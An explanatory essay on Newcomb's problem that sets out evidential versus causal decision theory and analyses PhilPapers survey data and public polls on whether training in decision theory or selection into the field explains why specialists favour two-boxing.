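# How training and expertise in decision theory affect choices in Newcomb's problem

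## Newcomb's problem and what training could change

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which led to a long series of papers.

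In Newcomb's problem, a person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all of this when she chooses.

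| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing | The predictor foresaw two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He wrote in the 1969 article that nearly everyone found the answer obvious, but they divided almost evenly over what it was, each side thinking "that the opposing half is just being silly". Jack Spencer quotes the remark in his review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, and attributes the lasting interest in the problem partly to this disagreement but mainly to what the problem shows about other philosophical issues. Most specialists in decision theory now favour two boxes, while most polls of people without training lean towards one. Courses in decision theory may turn one-boxers into two-boxers, but other things could produce the same gap.

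### The two arguments

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. A one-boxer then has a 99% chance of finding the million, and a two-boxer has a 1% chance of finding it. Weighting each payoff by its probability given the act (a conditional expectation) yields:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

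One-boxing can come out ahead even with a much less accurate predictor than that. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* by this method, and two-boxing is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000*p* exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy only has to be above 50.05%, which is slightly better than chance.

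Many readers of *Scientific American* did this calculation when Martin Gardner presented the problem in his column in 1973. Nozick went through their letters for a follow-up, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), and noted that many who recommended one box thought the figure resolved the puzzle. He also pointed out that the figure assumes every extra dollar is equally valuable. The cutoff is higher for someone who badly needs the first thousand and has less use for the rest.

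The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in place. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box holds the million. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever *q* is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect it. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one option does better in every state of the world.

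The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument for taking both boxes with an imagined friend who saw the boxes being filled and has agreed to signal which option would leave you richer. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you already know what she would advise, it seems you should take both boxes even if there is no such friend.

One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up rich. The textbook's answer for two-boxers is that people who fly business class also tend to be richer than people in economy, but not because they bought the ticket. A one-boxer who collects a million had a full box in front of her and could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

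Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection that Spencer reviews, disputes that way of comparing people. He would match them by what they could regard as open to them while deliberating. Compared this way, one-boxers are richer on average when the predictor is reliable but imperfect. Spencer objects that, by Ahmed's standard, we could improve a poor person's opportunities simply by deluding him about his prospects.

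Nozick's worry about one-box reasoning came from a different story. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines carriers towards scholarship. The man would prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he is S's son and will die young, so he picks baseball. Nozick, in Gardner's column, called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does can change who his father was. But he didn't think the story settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who answers a hard case by pointing to an easy one must also explain why the hard one is harder.

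### Good news and good results

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they use different kinds of probability. The two main theories of rational choice differ on which kind a chooser should use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act and recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. On the usual reading, it recommends two-boxing.

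The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard way of making the contrast exact, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. For an act A and possible states S, they separated two quantities:

- *V*(A), the news value of A, sums P(S given A) × the worth of doing A in S.
- *U*(A), the utility of A, sums P(if A were done, S would hold) × the worth of doing A in S.

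In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the million is there, given that the agent takes one box, is 0.99. But her choice doesn't cause the prediction, so the probability that the million would be there if she were to take one box is the probability that it is there at all. This probability, *q*, is the same if she were to take both boxes.

The distinction between causing an outcome and being evidence for it usually makes no practical difference. A student who studies for an exam both improves her chances of passing and gives herself evidence that she will pass. The distinction matters in cases like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

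Suppose you wake up after facing the boxes and can't remember what you did. Which choice would you rather learn you had made? Even a committed two-boxer might hope to learn that she took one box, since she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental paper, uses this question to separate what people would prefer to learn they had done from what they would prefer to do.

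Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the evidential view, denied that a person who is still deliberating can separate an act's value as news from its value as a thing to do, "for he makes the news". James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that a deliberating person can and must separate them. In his 1999 book he called the news value "auspiciousness" and the value as a thing to do "efficacy". He allows that both are real and thinks the conflict between them explains why people feel torn over Newcomb's problem, but he holds that people should always choose by efficacy.

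Joyce recounts in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Jeffrey first tried to resolve the problem with "ratificationism", roughly the rule that an act must still look best assuming one has decided on it. Jeffrey later came to doubt that solution and argued that people in Newcomb problems aren't making decisions at all.

People can choose one box without being evidential decision theorists. Several other theories also favour one box, and Huw Price and Yang Liu argue, in an essay Spencer discusses, that even CDT does on a subjectivist account of causation. So researchers can infer little about a person's reasoning from an answer of "one box" on a questionnaire.

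### What a student might learn

A student might arrive at university thinking that taking one box is plainly right, then learn the causal argument in a decision theory course. When Newcomb's problem comes up on the exam, she writes that a rational person takes both boxes because the contents are already settled. Her answer alone does not show what the course changed.

Training has changed the student's verdict, meaning what she says is rational or says she would do. It may not have changed her choice, meaning what she does when a payoff depends on it. With real boxes, real money and a predictor she trusts, she may take both boxes or only one. She might have written her exam answer only because she knew what the examiner wanted.

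She might also be sincere and still take one box. A participant in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, observed that even modest confidence in a theory that favours one box could justify taking it, because the stakes are so lopsided. With the 99% predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT, while two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under CDT. A student who is 95% sure of CDT could reasonably take one box because of the remaining 5%, at least if it makes sense to weigh the theories' dollar figures against each other.

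Training could also change her disposition, meaning how she would choose across problems of the same structure, including ones that nobody has labelled as Newcomb's problem. The textbook has a good example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. You and your partner in crime sit in separate cells. If you both confess, you each serve five years, and if you both stay silent, you each serve one. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. You care only about your own sentence, and your partner thinks so much like you that you are 80% confident she will do whatever you do.

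If you treat your choice as evidence about your partner's, your expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if you confess and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent, so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confessing, because your choice has no effect on your partner's and confessing shortens your sentence whatever she does, by three years if she confesses and by one if she doesn't. If our student two-boxes in the exam and stays silent in the cell, she may have learned the standard answer to a famous example without changing how she decides. Or she may not have noticed that the two cases are alike, which is a different shortcoming.

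Dispositions raise a further complication, because a causal decision theorist can have good reason to want the "wrong" one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Some of the *Scientific American* readers were thinking along these lines. If the forecast came after they had started considering the problem, they said, they would do their best to settle on one box, and a few hoped to switch to both at the last moment. (Nozick's comment was that they gave the predictor too little credit.)

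Most contributors to Ahmed's collection take rationality to apply to individual choices, but Preston Greene explores applying it to the dispositions behind them. Spencer notes that this approach leads to one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. A student who has learned this distinction could sincerely answer "both boxes" when asked what to do and "one box" when asked what kind of person to be.

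### Why experts and others might differ

An instruction effect is a change in a person's answers caused by teaching. For example, a student might favour one box in September, hear the dominance argument in October and favour two boxes in November. Teaching could also shift students towards one-boxing, because "training in decision theory" can mean quite different courses. The same Less Wrong participant guessed that graduate students would shift towards one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. This guess is not based on any measurement.

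A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain answers are more likely to enter or stay in a field. It can produce a large gap without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 first-year students favour one box and 350 favour two, and that 2% of the one-boxers and 8% of the two-boxers go on to specialise in decision theory. The field gains 13 one-boxers and 28 two-boxers, so two-boxers make up 68% of the new specialists, compared with 35% of the original students. People who find the causal argument compelling may be more likely to specialise because they enjoy the subject more, or because they get on better with teachers who already agree with them.

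Alternatively, the groups may be answering different questions. Someone who hears of a predictor that is almost never wrong may conclude that her choice somehow affects what is already in the box. If it did, CDT would recommend one-boxing too. She and the expert could then share a theory of rational choice and disagree only about whether her choice has this effect. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* discusses an argument by Dilip Ninan that even a slight suspicion that it does is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

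If a participant has credence *c* that her choice determines what is in the opaque box, then taking only that box adds $1,000,000*c* to her expected winnings through that possibility and costs her the $1,000 in the transparent box. She should therefore take one box, on purely causal grounds, whenever *c* is above one in a thousand. It would be hard to bring every participant's credence below that with a paragraph of instructions.

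These explanations can all be true at once, and the first and last are easy to confuse. A lecturer who stresses that the contents of the box are fixed may persuade a student to abandon her principle of choice, or may only correct her understanding of the setup and leave the principle unchanged. Her answer to "one box or two?" would switch in the same way in both cases, so asking only that question before and after the lecture can't distinguish them.

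## Surveys of philosophers, from undergraduates to decision theorists

Most of what we know about philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem comes from the PhilPapers Surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. Both surveys asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem, among many other philosophical questions. Among respondents who took a side in 2009, 47% of undergraduates, 60% of faculty and 70% of those who listed decision theory as an area of specialisation were two-boxers.

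Those numbers come from different people answering the same survey, so they don't measure how one student's answer changes with education. The figure for specialists rests on only 27 people.

### Who answered, and what the question was

The 2009 survey targeted the regular faculty of 99 departments, most of them leading PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries, and 931 faculty members responded. Volunteers from outside this group, including the 217 undergraduates, brought the total to 3,226. Students who choose to answer 30 questions on a philosophy website are probably keener than most, so the undergraduate figures are an unreliable guide to undergraduates in general.

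For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers widened the target group to 7,685 philosophers. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the group included all regular faculty in departments that grant a BA in philosophy and have at least four members. Elsewhere, it included philosophers who had published in English and whose department had at least four such people. After an invitation and up to two reminders, 1,785 philosophers (23%) completed the survey.

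With a response rate of 23%, the sample could easily be biased. For example, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than other philosophers, and women were less likely to respond than men. When the organisers reweighted the answers to match the target group's gender and specialisms, the share of two-boxers among those who took a side only fell from 55.6% to 55.0%. But reweighting can only correct for recorded traits, so it would not remove the bias if people who enjoy puzzles were more likely both to answer surveys and to take two boxes.

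Respondents identified themselves as specialists by including "Decision Theory" among the areas of specialisation they picked from a list of more than 30. Nobody checked their answers against publications or teaching, so the group may include people who work mainly on something else. Bourget and Chalmers treat the label as a useful but imperfect proxy for research expertise.

*PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), the organisers' planning document, gives the wording they used in both years: "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" The question doesn't specify the sums of money, the predictor's accuracy, or whether respondents should say what is rational or what they would do. Other questions in the 2020 survey were clearer on this last point. The trolley question includes "what ought one do?" in brackets, and the question about the experience machine, a device that would give you any experiences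 you like, includes "would you enter?". A philosopher who thinks two-boxing is rational but would take one box to be safe could sincerely give either answer to the Newcomb question. The survey recorded verdicts, and no money depended on them.

### Why the published percentages mislead

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* show that in 2009, 198 faculty favored one box (21.3%), 292 favored two (31.4%) and 441 answered "other" (47.4%). PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show 31.2% for one box and 39.0% for two. On these figures, both answers appear to have gained ground in eleven years, one-boxing by about ten percentage points and two-boxing by almost eight.

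This is almost entirely an effect of how the organisers counted. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* records that "other" in 2009 included respondents who accepted both answers, rejected both, called the question unclear, denied that there was a fact of the matter, said they were undecided or "insufficiently familiar with the issue", or skipped the question. All of them were counted in the 2009 total of 931. For the headline figures of 2020, the organisers first removed the 714 people who had skipped the question or said they were unfamiliar with it, so the percentages are of 1,071 people rather than 1,785. With those 714 included, the 2020 figures fall to 18.7% for one box and 23.4% for two. PhilPeople warns against comparing the headline numbers with those of 2009, partly for this reason and partly because the populations differ.

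Excluding people who say they aren't familiar enough with a question removes more respondents from Newcomb's problem than from almost any other question on the list. It removed only 15 from the question about God. In 2009, 1,254 of all 3,226 respondents said they weren't familiar enough with Newcomb's problem to answer.

Raw percentages also exaggerate the difference between undergraduates and faculty. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reproduces the 2009 undergraduate results, in which 40 chose one box, 35 chose two and 142 answered "other". Two-boxing nearly doubles from 16% of undergraduates to 31% of faculty, but one-boxing also rises, from 18% to 21%, because faculty are more likely to have a view. "Other" accounts for 65% of undergraduates, 47% of faculty and 13% of specialists.

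A fairer comparison uses the share among those who take a side, which is two-boxers divided by everyone who chose one of the two answers:

| Group | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who take a side | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates, 2009 | 40 | 35 | 47% | 36–58% |
| Target faculty, 2009 | 198 | 292 | 60% | 55–64% |
| Specialists, 2009 | 8 | 19 | 70% | 52–84% |
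| Target group, 2020 | 334 | 418 | 56% | 52–59% |
| Specialists, 2020 | 10 | 35 | 78% | 64–87% |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true shares that would be consistent with the result if it came from a random sample of that size. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the textbook formula for small samples. None of these groups was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. In 2020, respondents could endorse both answers, and the few who did are counted in both columns.

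The undergraduates split about evenly, and the interval is wide enough to allow a clear majority for either answer. Faculty leaned towards two boxes by 13 points more than undergraduates did, with an interval of about 1 to 25 points. So the students and professors who answered in 2009 probably did differ, but the difference could have been tiny.

### The specialists

The 31 specialists of 2009 were all members of the target faculty. Nineteen favored two boxes, with 13 accepting that view and six leaning toward it. Eight favored one box, with seven accepting and one leaning. Two were undecided and two gave some other answer. These numbers are far too small to show that one-boxers are more confident than two-boxers, but they don't fit the idea that one-boxing specialists haven't yet understood the causal argument.

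Excluding the specialists from the faculty total leaves 190 one-boxers and 273 two-boxers, a two-box share of 59%, compared with 70% among the specialists. The share is 11 points higher among specialists, with a 95% interval of −6 to 29 points, so the data available in 2009 did not establish that decision theorists favoured two-boxing more than other philosophers did.

In the 2020 survey, specialists in decision theory favored two-boxing more than other respondents did. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 21% of 48 specialists chose one box and 73% chose two, or 10 and 35 people. (The post gives the difference as 58 points, but it should be 52.) Among respondents who took a side, about 78% of specialists and 54% of the others were two-boxers, a gap of around 24 points, with an interval from 11 to 36. Bourget and Chalmers compared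 specialists in the relevant field with everyone else on every question, and the difference on Newcomb's problem was among the largest in the survey.

The forum post is by a firm one-boxer who calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" on this question and went looking for fields that did better. In the leading departments, only specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box over two. The two fields combined had only about 11 one-boxers and 8 two-boxers, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from this result.

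Of the 62 social and political philosophers in the leading departments who answered, 19% chose one box and 48% chose two, or about 12 people and 30. Among those who chose either option, 71% were two-boxers (interval 56% to 83%), which is close to the share among decision theorists in 2009. Some political philosophers study game theory, but as a group they have presumably had much less instruction in decision theory. The post suggests that one-boxing is more common in fields further from the culture of analytic philosophy (the dominant style in English-speaking departments), because specialists there think more like the general public. It acknowledges that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality don't fit this pattern, with 54% choosing two boxes and 23% choosing one. However, there were only 13 of them, and the post points out that a single email thread about Newcomb's problem could have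 produced that result.

### Little change in eleven years

To compare the 2009 and 2020 surveys, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments from 2020 that resembled the 99 from 2009. They counted respondents as one-boxers or two-boxers only if they endorsed a single answer, and moved those who were unfamiliar with the problem or skipped it back into "other". One-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among those who took a side, 60% were two-boxers in 2009 and 61% in 2020.

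Some of the 2009 faculty answered again in 2020, so their answers can be compared over time. In this group one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%. Among those who chose either option, the two-box share again moved from about 60% to 61%. These are net figures, so they would not show equal numbers of people switching in each direction. Still, if reading more philosophy steadily pushed established professors towards two boxes, some effect should have appeared after eleven years. Any effect of training probably comes earlier, before people get permanent jobs.

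*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that two-boxing seems to have become more popular among decision theorists in the comparable departments, but notes that the numbers are small. Among those who took a side, the share who favored two-boxing rose from 19 of 27 (70%) to about 16 of 21 (76%). That change has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so it is almost no evidence of a real shift.

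If graduate courses were responsible for two-boxing, we might expect younger philosophers to two-box more. Gibbard and Harper published their account of causal decision theory in 1978, so philosophers who finished their training before then couldn't have studied it as students. The organisers' list of the strongest correlations with year of birth includes veganism and belief in the possibility of time travel, but not Newcomb's problem. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because with around 900 usable answers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.13 to make the list. Most respondents were also born between 1960 and 1989, so few trained before 1978, and those few may have read the later literature anyway.

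In the 2020 data, philosophers in the leading departments favored two boxes more than other philosophers did, a difference that no one seems to have pointed out. Subtracting the leading departments from the full target group leaves roughly 199 philosophers for one box and 210 for two. That is 51% for two boxes, against 61% in the leading departments. Philosophers outside the leading departments were also less familiar with the problem. About 53% of them gave an answer that counted, compared with 73% in the leading departments.

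Nearly all of these people are professional academics with long training in philosophy, yet as a group they answer much like the undergraduates of 2009. General philosophical training doesn't seem to be enough to produce a majority for two boxes. It may take specific training in places where people discuss Newcomb's problem, or perhaps leading departments hire people who are already inclined to two-box.

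### What goes with two-boxing

If selection explains the pattern, two-boxers and decision theorists should share other traits that have little to do with Newcomb's problem. To some extent they do. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in 2009 most theists with an opinion took one box, while atheists favoured two. Two-boxers were also more likely to be physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical. Decision theorists were more atheistic and more physicalist than faculty in general.

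Atheism explains little of the specialists' 11-percentage-point lead in two-boxing. The correlation between atheism and two-boxing was only 0.125, which translates very roughly into a 16-point difference between atheists and theists. Atheists already made up 83% of the faculty who took a side on God, so even if every decision theorist had been an atheist, this would have raised their two-boxing rate by only about 3 points.

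In 2020, decision theorists were also more likely than other philosophers to favour capitalism over socialism, and to think that a person would survive having her brain replaced by a digital emulation. They were also more likely to hold a Humean view of practical reason, on which reasons for action depend on what a person wants. A course in decision theory could teach the Humean view, since the theory starts from a person's desires. It's harder to see how it would teach anyone to favour capitalism or to believe in surviving an upload. Some of the difference between decision theorists and other philosophers must therefore come from who goes into the field, or from the influence of others in it.

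Virtue ethicists were among the few large groups that leaned towards one box in 2020, by 112 to 100. This may be chance, since sorting the answers to one question by the answers to 99 others will produce some patterns by luck, and nobody seems to have predicted this one. One possible explanation is that virtue ethics is concerned with what kind of person to be, and the predictor rewards being the kind of person who takes one box.

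### How much selection would it take?

If teaching had no effect and nobody ever changed their mind, how much more likely than one-boxers would two-boxing undergraduates have to be to become specialists, given the 2009 figures?

Among the undergraduates there were 35 two-boxers for every 40 one-boxers, or odds of 0.875 to 1. Among the specialists the odds were 19 to 8, or 2.375 to 1. Selection alone could explain this difference if two-boxers were about 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become specialists (2.375 ÷ 0.875), though the samples are small enough that any ratio from 1.1 to 7 would fit. A ratio of 1.7 would be enough to explain the difference between the undergraduates and the faculty as a whole.

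A factor of 2.7 could build up over several stages. A student has to apply to graduate school, finish a doctorate, find a permanent job and settle on decision theory as a field. If two-boxers were 28% more likely than one-boxers to get through each of these four stages, the combined factor would be 2.7. Teachers could produce a 28% advantage by being slightly more impressed by students who agree with them.

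Selection is probably much stronger in some other areas of philosophy. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, so the odds of being a theist differed by a factor of about 17. Most of that difference is presumably due to selection, because religious people have an obvious reason to study the philosophy of religion. But while faith can be a reason to choose a career, hardly anyone becomes a decision theorist because they favor two-boxing. Selection among decision theorists would have to act on something that accompanies two-boxing, such as a taste for formal arguments or a willingness to follow one to an unpopular conclusion.

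If there were no selection and teaching only turned some one-boxers into two-boxers, about 24% of one-boxers would have to switch to match the faculty, and about 44% to match the specialists. A combination of selection and teaching could also produce the specialists' figure. For example, if two-boxers were 1.6 times as likely as one-boxers to become specialists, 29% of the remaining one-boxers would have to switch.

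Both calculations leave out the largest group, the 65% of undergraduates who took no side. Teaching might only give people their first opinion, without converting anyone. For every 100 undergraduates in 2009, 18 favoured one box and 16 favoured two, while for every 100 specialists, 26 favoured one box and 61 favoured two. One-boxing is therefore more common among specialists when we count everybody. We could get from the student figures to the specialist figures without any one-boxer changing her mind if 86% of the people who formed a new opinion chose two boxes.

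| If this were the only cause | To match the 2009 faculty | To match the 2009 specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection of two-boxers | 1.7 times as likely to get there | 2.7 times as likely |
| Conversion of one-boxers | 24% switch | 44% switch |
| New opinions among those without one | 84% choose two boxes | 86% choose two boxes |

The two percentages in the last row are very close. It may be that about 85% of people who first make up their minds about Newcomb's problem inside professional philosophy choose two boxes. Specialists would then differ from other faculty mainly in that more of them have made up their minds. I find this explanation more natural than large numbers of people changing their minds. But the agreement between the two numbers could easily be a coincidence, since the specialist figure comes from 31 people. The undecided students who went on in philosophy may also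 have already been inclined towards two boxes.

### The case for an instruction effect

Students of decision theory meet many arguments for two-boxing. A typical reading list might start with Gibbard and Harper's paper and go on to David Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), which defends the theory. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?", published the same year, Lewis answered the complaint that one-boxers end up with more money. He replied that the predictor has set things up to reward irrationality, so the rational chooser never had the chance to get the million. Joyce's book gives the causal theory a full mathematical foundation. A student who works through these readings comes away with a reason to two-box and a reply to the most obvious objection. She may well read one-boxers such as Ahmed too, but often as critics of the standard view.

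This could change what she says in at least two ways. She might come to see that the causal argument is better than she had thought. A committed two-boxer will naturally take the surveys to show that people who think harder about the problem get it right more often. The surveys can't confirm that. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data don't show whether specialist opinion tracks the truth, or even whether specialising influences people's views rather than the reverse. About a fifth of the specialists who took a side in 2020 also still favoured one box, which is a little awkward if the argument is decisive.

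Alternatively, the student might conform. That can be reasonable, since a view held by most experts has some evidence in its favor. Even the one-boxer who opened the discussion in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* wrote that philosophers' opinion gave him reason to re-examine his own. Students may also look up to prominent two-boxers such as David Lewis. In 2020, 117 respondents described themselves or their work as Lewisian, which put him level with Wittgenstein and behind only Aristotle, Hume and Kant. Another participant in the discussion thought two-boxing appeals to people's image of themselves as rational, because one-boxing feels like magical thinking. Philosophy students presumably care about that image more than most people do.

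The best sign that a community can shape people's verdicts comes from Less Wrong, a website outside academic philosophy. Its main writers on decision theory argue for one-boxing, and its readers favour one box by about nine to one. But those readers chose to join the community, so selection could again explain their preference.

The two-box share in comparable departments barely changed between the two surveys, which counts against conformity, at least among professors. Many philosophers could have learned after 2009 that their colleagues, and decision theorists especially, favoured two boxes. When planning the second survey, Bourget and Chalmers considered the results of the first so well known that they dropped a companion exercise in which philosophers had guessed how their colleagues would answer. Tenured professors may be the least likely to change their minds because of a poll, so this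 doesn't rule out conformity among graduate students.

The surveys are reasonably consistent with instruction making people more likely to two-box. Two-boxing is more common in groups with more exposure to the subject, and most undergraduates have no view that teaching would have to change. But the surveys are about as consistent with selection, in which people already inclined to two-box are more likely to study decision theory. Courses in decision theory alone also don't easily explain the results for social and political philosophers. I suspect that both causes operate and that much of the effect of teaching comes from students forming their first opinions. The surveys alone can't show this, because none of them questioned the same people before and after a course.

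### Following the same students

The obvious remedy is to ask the same students twice. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks students' answers to Newcomb's problem through a philosophy degree, or even one that compares each student's answers before and after a single lecture on it. Teachers of decision theory often ask for a show of hands, but this only records totals. If the number of two-boxers in a class rises from 20 to 26, we can't tell whether six students switched to two-boxing, twelve switched to it and six switched away, or different students attended.

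Matched answers are far more informative and don't require a huge class. Suppose teaching moves people by 13 percentage points, the difference between undergraduates and faculty in 2009, and all the movement is towards two boxes. In a class of 50 students who start with a view, six or seven would switch. If teaching had no effect and six students switched at random, all six would switch in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Comparing two separate groups, as the PhilPapers Surveys do, would require about 230 people with a view in each group to have a good chance of detecting the same 13-point difference.

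A useful study would survey students before the first class and give them a full description of the problem, so that fewer would say they were unfamiliar with it. It would record "no view" as a separate answer, to distinguish students who changed their minds from those who formed a first opinion. It would also need a comparison group of similar students in another course, such as ethics, since people sometimes change their answers just because they have had longer to think. It should survey the students again a year later, when nobody is grading their answers. Economists have also needed early measurements in the dispute over whether their courses make students more selfish or attract students who already are.

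Selection would be harder to study, because so few students become specialists. If one in a hundred did, researchers would have to follow 3,000 undergraduates for a decade or more to end up with 30 decision theorists, about as many as answered in 2009. It would be easier to study the early stages of the path. Researchers could poll a required introductory class, then record who signs up for the optional course in decision theory, who finishes it and who applies to graduate school. If two-boxers were 28% more likely to take each step, the difference would begin to show with a few hundred students at the first stage, and researchers would no longer have to guess the 2.7 figure.

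## Polls of readers and online communities

Magazines, newspapers and websites have put Newcomb's problem to far more people than the PhilPapers Surveys reached. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in all four polls discussed here, but the margin ranged from 7 percentage points among Guardian readers to about 80 among Less Wrong readers.

### The letters to Scientific American

In Gardner's follow-up column of March 1974, Nozick counted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Of the other 22, five suggested some way of cheating, 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor can't exist. One-boxers were 71% of the 126 who took a side (95% interval 62% to 78%). Slate reports that the letters as a whole favoured one box by five to two, about the same ratio.

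*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives different figures: 652 replies, of which 483 (74%) were for one box and the rest for two. Neither 652 nor 483 appears in the March 1974 column, the only Gardner column in the paper's reference list.

Nozick's count of 89 to 37 in favor of one box and the count of 483 out of 652 could both come from the same mail. If the 652 included Nozick's 126, then 75% of the remaining 526 chose one box, and a difference of four points between batches of those sizes is well within chance. The total is harder to explain. About 15% of the letters Nozick sorted took neither side, so 652 people who took a side would imply roughly 766 letters. Nozick says he was invited to read "more than 650 pages of letters", which is too few pages for 766 letters unless many more arrived later. Someone may have mistaken pages for people, but this is a guess and doesn't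 explain the 483. Nozick's figures are safer to quote, and both counts show a similar majority for one box.

The letter writers weren't a cross-section of the public. Nozick quotes several physicists, a political scientist and an economist, William Bamberger. Bamberger was almost the only two-boxer who tried to explain where the one-boxers went wrong. He thought they were comparing the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should have compared what a given person would get from each choice.

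One-boxers tried harder to rebut the dominance argument, but many of them mistook it for an attempt to outwit the predictor and objected that the predictor would foresee this. Nozick replied that a two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

Some of the letter writers also solved a slightly different problem. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, thought the situation was equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert, of the National Research Council of Canada, compared it to acting first and having a mind reader in the next room guess what you did. If you move first, your act can influence the guess, so CDT also recommends taking one box. Several other readers thought that if the conditions could be met, we might have to accept that causes can work backwards in time.

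Two-boxers could have unexpected reasons too. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture in favour of free will and against a predictor he identified with God. He expected to lose the million and thought the gesture was worth it. Nothing in his letter resembles causal decision theory. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 89 to 37 split in answers as a count of evidential and causal decision theorists.

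### Two mass polls

The largest of the four polls had the closest to an even split. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 14*, recalls debating the problem in the Guardian in 2016 against Arif Ahmed, who argued for one-boxing. Of the 31,854 readers who voted, 53.5% agreed with Ahmed. With a sample this large, chance would move the result by only about half a percentage point in either direction.

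Edmonds had given readers the argument about a friend who can see into the opaque box, but it did not persuade most of them. Ahmed had told them that if he had to choose between being rational and being rich, "I'll take the money every time." Among the voters, 46.5% were two-boxers, compared with 47% of the 2009 philosophy undergraduates who took a side. The undergraduate figure is too imprecise to make much of the match, but the similarity suggests that those students' starting point was not unusual.

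Edmonds himself has since switched to one-boxing. He had long been a two-boxer because he assumed that a cause must come before its effect. Conversations with Huw Price persuaded him that quantum mechanics at least leaves room for backward causation. Price also holds that a cause is simply a means to an end, so one-boxing counts as a cause of the million being in the box. Edmonds still accepts that one should choose by effects, but he changed his mind about what the effects are. Readers who have thought about the problem for only five minutes could presumably change their minds in the same way, since Edmonds did so even after arguing the case in a national newspaper.

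A newer poll produced a much wider margin. Two-thirds of more than 24,000 respondents from the audience of the YouTube science channel Veritasium were one-boxers, Yost and Mebius report in the channel's video *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, released by March 2026. The team ran the poll before finishing the video, so the respondents had not heard its arguments, though some may already have known the puzzle.

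In the video's version, the predictor is a supercomputer that has been right about thousands of people facing the same choice. It set up the boxes before the player had heard of the problem. The presenters tell viewers not to worry about how the computer makes its predictions, so viewers can imagine a mechanism that makes their choice matter. One participant grants that the two-box argument makes sense, then adds that merely having such thoughts might lead the computer to leave the box empty. Readers of *Scientific American* made much the same point in 1973.

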